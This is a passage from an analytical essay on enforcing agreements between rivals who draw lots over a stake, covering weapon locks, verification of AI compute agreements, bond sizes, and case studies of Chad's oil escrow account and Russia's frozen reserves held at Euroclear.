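Larger deposits leave the loser less able to contest the result, but also less able to stop the winner from taking its other possessions. Active shields could solve the second problem. Suppose each agent deposits 80 units and keeps 20, and the winner collects all 160 as weapons that work only in defence. If the loser attacks, its 20 units face 180, and its chance of winning is 0.1. If the winner attacks, it can use only its own 20 units against the loser's 20, so an attack is worthwhile only for possessions worth more than 30, just as before the draw. With ordinary weapons, the winner would attack for anything worth more than about 17.

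Patell and Guest say that rivals would need to check that each weapon has the constraint, that its owner can't remove it, and that the owner isn't building other weapons without it. The rivals would also need to check that shields make up a large enough part of the owner's arsenal. Petrie and colleagues add that, for drones and similar weapons, even if the chip inside enforces the limit, it is very hard to guarantee that the owner won't swap it for another when war breaks out.

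#### Penalties that start by themselves

Automatic degradation works in the opposite way to an active shield. The owner's weapons work normally, but if the owner attacks first, some of its important assets lock or destroy themselves. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that cuts the power to military data centres. In a draw, a switch like this would make fighting more damaging for the loser and might also weaken it during the fight.

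They find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a participant complained of serious violations, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany made such a complaint in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later without a vote to reimpose them. But Russia and China refused to recognise them, and sanctions, unlike a power switch, need governments to carry them out.

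#### Faking an attack and hiding one

Active shields and automatic degradation both depend on detecting who attacked. A code doesn't, but somebody has to decide when to release it.

| Lock | What triggers it | How the owner could cheat | How a rival could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive action link | The right code | Remove or replace the lock | Get the code withheld, then attack |
| Active shield | Signs that the owner is under attack | Fake an attack on itself | Hide its own attack, so the weapons stay locked |
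| Automatic degradation | Signs that the owner has attacked | Hide its own attack | Fake an attack by the owner |

Whether it is easier to fake a trigger or hide a real one depends on the evidence used. If the trigger is a signed message, a rival may be able to block it by jamming the signal, but would have to break the cryptography to forge it. If the trigger is a reading from a radar or earthquake sensor, it may be easier to cause a false alarm than to attack without leaving a trace. Each side also has a reason to propose tests that it secretly knows how to fool, which could make it hard to agree on any test.

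A simpler limit avoids part of this problem. Patell and Guest imagine a Minuteman III missile programmed to disable itself when it enters a rival's airspace. This limit depends only on the missile's location, not on who started the war. The owner might still feed the missile a false position, but that may be easier to guard against than a staged attack. In a draw, such a missile could protect a stake within the winner's borders without threatening the loser's territory.

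### What inspectors could verify

None of these locks affects a chip or weapon that the other side doesn't know about. Hidden units also matter more when the rivals use locks. Suppose each agent has locked all 100 of its declared units, and the holder unlocks only the winner's after the draw. About 18 hidden units are then enough to make the loser fight, compared with 36 when the winner collects everything.

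In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give inspectors two tasks, checking that the declared computing was what the owner said it was and checking that no large amount of undeclared computing took place. They describe six sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept network traffic, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying.

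They think each kind could eventually verify compliance on its own, but states could probably get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The methods that rely on people need less preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to cheat. An interview is of little use if the engineer lies well, and a whistleblower programme needs at least one person willing to talk.

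#### Declared chips

Inspectors can learn a lot about a known data centre from random checks. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* calculates that if 3,000 random samples of the centre's work all match its reports, inspectors can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.1 per cent of the work was misreported. A large data centre needs no more checks than a small one. Each side repeats the sampled work on its own computers and compares the results, so neither has to trust the other's chips.

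The inspectors would still need guards or cameras to make sure that nobody tampered with the equipment. They would also have to work out the cause of any mismatch, which could come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that changed a single bit. If the winner could switch off the loser's chips after one mismatch, the loser would have good reason to fear that the winner would use an accidental error as an excuse. Requiring a hundred mismatches would reduce that risk but let the loser cheat a little and blame the software.

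*Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states couldn't verify compliance with rules about computing in data centres today, but could after five years of serious effort. For weapons that use AI, it concludes that states could verify very little now and only somewhat more after five years, partly because armies won't let rivals examine their weapons closely.

#### Undeclared chips

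Finding hidden chips is a different problem. Scher and Thiergart think secret data centres may be hard to detect, and that developers could split a large training run among many smaller sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips each. They recommend tracking the chips themselves, because only a few factories make them. Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras straight away. But the vast majority of the methods Scher and Thiergart discuss would need years of research first, and a count that starts now could miss chips already hidden.

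The loser may not need many chips. Baker and colleagues consider only operations that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. That threshold would catch a large training run, but a loser that only ran a model it already had might stay well below it. Petrie and colleagues expect that determined groups will always have access to some chips outside any such system.

Some proposed limits would even leave this route open on declared chips. Scher and Thiergart favour putting chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The owner could run a model and send out its answers, but couldn't efficiently combine the groups to train a new one. This would stop a loser that needed a better model to attack, but not one that could attack with the model it had.

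#### New chips without locks

A state that can make its own chips could also leave the agreement gradually, by producing chips without locks. Petrie and colleagues argue that it would often have little reason to do this. In their model, a state gains nothing by cheating if the others notice soon enough to keep its chance of winning the AI race to 75 per cent or less. This holds if an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and winning it would be less than about one and a half times as good as the agreement.

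A rough calculation gives similar limits. If staying in the agreement is worth 1, winning the race 1.5, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe 0, then cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as staying in.

The agreement is worth less to a state that has just lost a draw. If its value to that state has fallen from 1 to 0.5, the state does better by cheating once its chance of winning the race reaches about 37 per cent. The winner would need to detect unlocked chips much earlier and to watch the loser's factories as well as its data centres.

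## Can rivals deposit a bond in place of the stake?

Rivals who can neither hand over the stake nor lock it can each deposit a bond, such as gold or company shares, before the draw. Depositing a bond first is much safer than shipping missiles first, because the bond barely changes who would win a fight. But a strong rival who loses the draw is also still as strong as before, so the bond must be large enough that the prospect of losing it deters even that rival from fighting.

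### How large the bond has to be

If the loser of the draw accepts the result, it gets nothing from the stake but recovers its bond, B. If it fights, it can expect qV − c from the fight and loses the bond. It therefore accepts the result if

B ≥ qV − c

With V = 100, c = 15 and q = 0.4, a fight is worth 25 to the loser, so the bond must be at least 25.

This assumes that the loser never gets the bond back, even if it wins the fight. But a victorious army might force the holder to open the vault, or demand the bond in a peace treaty. The loser then forfeits the bond only if it also loses the fight, which has a probability of 1 − q. The bond has to be larger to make up for this:

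B ≥ (qV − c) / (1 − q)

| Loser's chance of winning a fight (q) | Bond needed if fighting always forfeits it | Bond needed if winning the fight recovers it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | None |
| 0.2 | 5 | About 6 |
| 0.4 | 25 | About 42 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 70 |
| 0.7 | 55 | About 183 |
| 0.9 | 75 | 750 |

For a weak loser, the two columns are almost the same because it has little to gain from fighting and would probably lose the bond. A loser with a 90 per cent chance of winning has much more to gain, and if victory recovers the bond, it forfeits the bond only one time in ten. Once the loser's chance of winning, q, is above 0.575, a bond that it can recover by winning must be worth more than the stake to deter it from fighting.

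The required bond therefore depends on what happens to it after a breach. If the holder pays it to the winner of the draw as compensation, a loser that then defeats the winner can take it back, and the winner has a reason to provoke a fight or invent a breach. Having the holder destroy the bond is safer. Destroying both sides' weapons would make the odds even again, while destroying a bond such as a painting would not change the odds.

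The two bonds should also be kept in separate places. The winner may have to leave its bond with the holder for years to back a promise not to attack the loser's other possessions. If the loser could seize both bonds by winning a fight, each bond would have to be worth (qV − c)/(1 − 2q). That is 125 when q is 0.4, and no bond is large enough once q reaches 0.5.

#### What a party has left to pledge

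Each party has to fund its bond from assets outside the stake. Two large companies drawing lots for one contract can easily do this. Two governments contesting the source of most of their power may have little else of comparable value. An armed movement that lives off local taxes could have a good chance of winning a war but almost nothing to deposit.

A party could borrow the bond, but if it is willing to break its word about the draw, it may not repay the loan either. The lender would then have more to lose from forfeiture than the borrower.

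Bonds are more useful when the rivals have also deposited some of their strength, because that lowers q. In the example with two agents, a bond of 15 makes a 40 per cent deposit sufficient. If an agent can recover its bond by winning the fight, each agent has to deposit about 48 per cent.

### A bond from a much stronger state

Patell and Guest study an extreme case, in which AI might let the United States defeat any rival at almost no risk. A rival that expects this may attack while it still can. Their model has no draw, but the United States, much like the loser of a draw, has to convince others that it won't use its strength later.

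In the model, the American government is either restrained and would gain nothing by crushing its rival, or aggressive and would gain V_D. Only the government knows which. It first deposits an amount m. The rival sees the deposit and decides whether to start a war. If the rival waits, the government gets its advantage and can either use it and forfeit m, or leave it unused and get m back.

An aggressive government gains V_D − m if it uses the advantage and nothing if it doesn't, so the deposit m restrains it only if m is at least V_D. If V_D is 100 and the deposit is 60, the government will make the deposit, wait, and then attack for a gain of 40. The condition is the first bond formula with q = 1 and c = 0, which roughly describes an overwhelming advantage. If a victorious United States could also take the deposit back, no deposit would be large enough to restrain it.

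The rival can't learn from the deposit which kind of government it faces. Both kinds want to avoid an early war, so an aggressive government will copy any deposit a restrained one would make. An exception is an aggressive government that fears leaving its advantage unused more than it fears an early war. A large enough deposit works anyway, because it removes the gain from attacking.

With a smaller deposit, the rival has to rely on the government being restrained and staying that way. Patell and Guest calculate that the rival attacks first if the chance of the government turning aggressive is greater than the rival's loss from an early war divided by its loss from being crushed later. If those losses are 20 and 200, a chance above 10 per cent is enough to start a war.

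#### When to return the bond

Whatever date is set for returning the deposit, the United States could behave until then, collect its money and attack the next day. One remedy is to house chips abroad, where they can stay indefinitely. Patell and Guest also suggest returning the deposit a long time after American AI reaches an agreed level, which would give rivals a few years to negotiate or catch up.

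A draw has the same problem. The holder has to keep the loser's bond for as long as the loser could profit from fighting over the stake. For a piece of territory, that may be forever.

#### A large deposit can become small

Patell and Guest worry most about the size of the bond. A deposit large enough to restrain an aggressive government may be too large for any government to agree to. It could also stop being a restraint, because AI might make the United States so rich that a sum that looks enormous today would be trivial. Suppose a country deposits a tenth of its annual output and its economy then grows by 30 per cent a year. After ten years the economy is nearly 14 times as large, and the deposit is worth less than 1 per cent of a year's output.

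Patell and Guest speculate that the United States could add to the deposit as its economy grows. But it would have to promise to keep paying as it became stronger, and it could break that promise too. A missed payment would at least give the rival some warning.

They also suggest depositing things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. These fit Williamson's advice to choose a pledge that its owner values more than the holder does. But a government able to dominate the world seems unlikely to hold back just to recover the original Declaration of Independence. Shares in the leading AI companies would gain value as the economy grew, but the US government could order those companies to remove the holder from their shareholder registers.

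#### Stealing it back

An aggressive United States might use the same AI to take its bond back by force. Patell and Guest partly answer this by suggesting that the holder could destroy the bond as soon as it noticed an attack on the rival. The United States would then have to strike the rival and the holder at once, which is harder than attacking the rival alone. In the table, a reliable threat to destroy the bond reduces the amount needed at q = 0.9 from 750 to 75.

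But they think a smaller deposit may be enough to prevent an early war if the rival doubts that the United States will get such an advantage, or that it would use it.

### Depositing the income: Chad's oil account

A government that won't give up an oilfield may still agree to deposit what the field earns. Chad did this to get a pipeline. The country is landlocked, and the oil companies, led by ExxonMobil, wouldn't build an export route through Cameroon without an international lender as a partner. The World Bank joined in 2000 on condition that Chad spend most of its oil money on reducing poverty.

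The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009) describes the terms. The companies paid Chad's royalties and dividends into an escrow account in London, and repayments on the pipeline loans came out first. A tenth of the royalties and dividends went into a fund for future generations. Most of the rest was for "priority sectors" such as health, education and roads, with 5 per cent of the royalties set aside for the oil-producing region. The government could spend only the remainder freely. Taxes on the oil business never passed through the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Chad's Oil Troubles*.

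In 2000, before any oil had flowed, the companies paid Chad an initial bonus of 25 million dollars. The agreement didn't cover this money, so it stayed outside the account, and the government spent a large part of it on military equipment. The account itself worked fairly well at first. By December 2005 Chad had earned nearly 400 million dollars in direct oil revenue, and 256 million of it had paid for poverty projects.

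#### The dispute of 2006

By then President Idriss Déby was facing a growing rebellion and wanted money for weapons. On 29 December 2005 Chad changed its oil law without the World Bank's consent. It abolished the fund for future generations, took the 36 million dollars in it, and made security a priority sector. A week later the Bank suspended its loans to Chad and stopped the government's withdrawals from the London account. The freeze was automatic under the agreement, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Bank freezes pipeline funds to Chad* (2006). It blocked about 125 million dollars.

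Rebels attacked Chad's capital in April 2006. The next day a government minister said Chad would "turn off the oil tap" on 18 April unless it got its money back, the Taipei Times (2006) reported. He said Chad couldn't pay salaries and pensions, and denied that the threat had anything to do with the fighting. The government later postponed the deadline to the end of the month. It offered to keep the oil flowing if the oil companies paid at least 100 million dollars themselves, according to Reuters' *US envoy Donald Yamamoto arrives in Chad amid doubts over oil deal* (2006).

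Stopping production would have hurt Chad too, but the Bank conceded several points. An interim deal on 27 April allowed Chad to spend 30 per cent of its direct oil revenue freely, twice the old share, and to get the frozen money back over three months. The Bank also accepted the end of the fund for future generations. In July Chad promised to spend 70 per cent of its whole budget on the priority sectors.

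The account had also proved easy to bypass, and one person told the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group that it offered little protection. For a time the oil companies stopped paying into it at Chad's request, with the lenders' permission. There were unconfirmed reports that Chad had threatened to nationalise their business.

#### How the arrangement ended

In 2007 Chad spent about 58 per cent of its budget on the priority sectors instead of 70, mainly because military spending had risen sharply. In 2008 the World Bank asked Chad to repay what it still owed on the oil projects. Chad paid 65.7 million dollars in September, and the Bank stopped overseeing Chad's oil money.

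That repayment was about 3 per cent of the government's revenue for the year. Oil had raised that revenue from about 112 million dollars in 2000 to more than 2 billion in 2008. The Bank's loans mattered a great deal to Chad when the Bank designed the account, but hardly mattered a few years later. This is the growth problem that Patell and Guest expect AI to cause. Oil prices drove much of the change, and the Los Angeles Times' *Oil's Promise Still a Dream* noted during the dispute that these prices had weakened the Bank's position.

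Depositing income also gives the holder much less than depositing the asset. The Bank could freeze only the money already in the London account. Chad still had the oil in the ground, and it could threaten the companies that paid into the account because their wells were on Chadian soil. Rivals who use income as a bond would do better to choose income from buyers abroad, whom the depositor can't threaten, and to let a large balance build up before the draw.

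The account is an imperfect test of escrow, since Chad had no rival in the arrangement and the World Bank was both its creditor and its enforcer. The evaluators think it did some good, because the priority sectors probably got more than they would have without the Bank. They blame the failure mainly on the government's lack of commitment, though the government blamed threats to its security. The loser of a draw is likely to lack commitment and to feel threatened too.

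### Russia's frozen reserves

Russia never agreed to a bond, but its central bank kept a large part of its reserves in Europe. The European Union froze them after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Most are at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. Euroclear had 204 billion euros of frozen Russian assets at the end of September 2026, according to a report on a Russian state news site (Мамаев, 2026, *Euroclear в 2026 году получил 3,6 млрд евро процентных доходов*).

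Europe has treated the income from frozen Russian assets differently from the assets themselves. Euroclear reinvests the money and gives most of the profit to the EU, which uses it to support Ukraine. These payments have totaled about 8 billion euros since 2024. Belga reports in *Frozen Russian assets at Euroclear pass 200 bn euro mark* that some of the income goes back into the blocked account, so the frozen total keeps rising.

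Governments have tried to go further and finance Ukraine with the frozen Russian assets, but Belgium blocked the plan last winter and the EU borrowed 90 billion euros on the markets instead. In August, Sweden, the Netherlands, Spain and Poland asked for new talks about the assets, according to Meduza's *Four EU countries push Brussels to reopen the frozen Russian assets debate* (2026).

On 18 November the European Commission proposed lending Ukraine another 45 billion euros, which Ukraine would repay only after Russia paid compensation for the war. The same day, the EU's ambassador in Kyiv said that bringing Russia's frozen assets into talks on the next long-term budget "would make the discussion impossible" (Shandra, 2026, *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*).

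#### Why the holder has kept the money

Euroclear has strong reasons not to give up the Russian assets. Its chief executive warned in November that handing them over could bankrupt the company, according to Москва 24's *Глава Euroclear Урбен предупредила о риске банкротства из-за передачи активов РФ* (2026). The assets make up more than 80 per cent of its balance sheet, and Euroclear could still owe Russia the money after giving them away. Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026) reports that it holds more than 45 trillion euros for its clients, over 200 times the value of the Russian assets. A holder with so much other business can lose far more by alarming its clients than it could gain from one deposit.

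But Euroclear has to obey the governments above it. Russia's central bank won a judgment against the company in a Moscow court in May 2026, and a court there rejected Euroclear's appeal in July. Euroclear doesn't recognise the ruling, and an EU regulation stops the central bank from collecting the 200 billion euros in Europe. The central bank challenged that regulation in September, according to Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026). A bond requires that the depositor can't take the money back, and so far Russia hasn't been able to. But Russia has also had no say over the interest or the terms of release, and few states would post a bond on those terms.

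#### A bond that may never come back

Freezing about 200 billion euros of Russian assets didn't make Russia withdraw from Ukraine. This is weak evidence against bonds, because nobody had told Russia before the invasion exactly what it would forfeit. A freeze without a clear way to end it also gives the owner little reason to change course.

The bond formula can take this into account. Let f be the chance that the holder keeps the bond even though the loser has accepted the result. By fighting, the loser then gives up only a 1 − f chance of recovering it, so the smallest sufficient bond is

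B = (qV − c) / (1 − f)

With q = 0.4, the bond needed to restrain a loser rises from 25 to 50 if the loser sees an even chance of never getting its money back. If the loser is sure that the money is gone, no bond will restrain it. Rivals therefore have to make the bond's return as certain as its forfeiture, and the holder has to return it even to a party that the holder's own government dislikes.

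### Reputation as collateral

A party can also pledge its reputation. If others stop making agreements with a party that has broken one, it loses whatever those agreements would have brought. No third party has to hold a reputation, and the loser can't take it back by force. But nobody can set its value in advance, whereas rivals can choose how much gold to deposit.

Suppose the two agents draw lots for a new stake worth 100 every year, without depositing anything. A fair draw is worth 50 to each, and a fight is worth 35. If the loser fights this year, it gains 35 now, but from then on the agents fight over every stake, which costs it 15 a year. If it values next year's benefits at a fraction δ of this year's, the loser accepts the result when

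15δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 35

This holds if δ is at least 0.7. A bond of 20 that the loser always forfeits by fighting would lower the threshold to 0.5, so reputation and money can substitute for each other.

The calculation works only if there will be another draw and this year's result doesn't decide it. The Mafia's construction contracts meet both conditions. Chad's reputation with lenders restrained it less once it earned more from oil than from foreign aid.

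Patell and Guest doubt that reputation could restrain a state with overwhelming power. Other countries can punish a broken promise only if the state will still need them later, and such a state might not. Its own voters may not mind a broken promise to a foreign enemy, especially if they benefit from it. The state would still lose something, since it would have to rule others by force instead of prospering peacefully, but Patell and Guest think this loss alone is probably too small to make its promise believable.

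The same is true of a draw for a stake that would let the winner decide every later dispute. The loser can't expect another fair draw, so it has no future agreements to lose by fighting over the stake.
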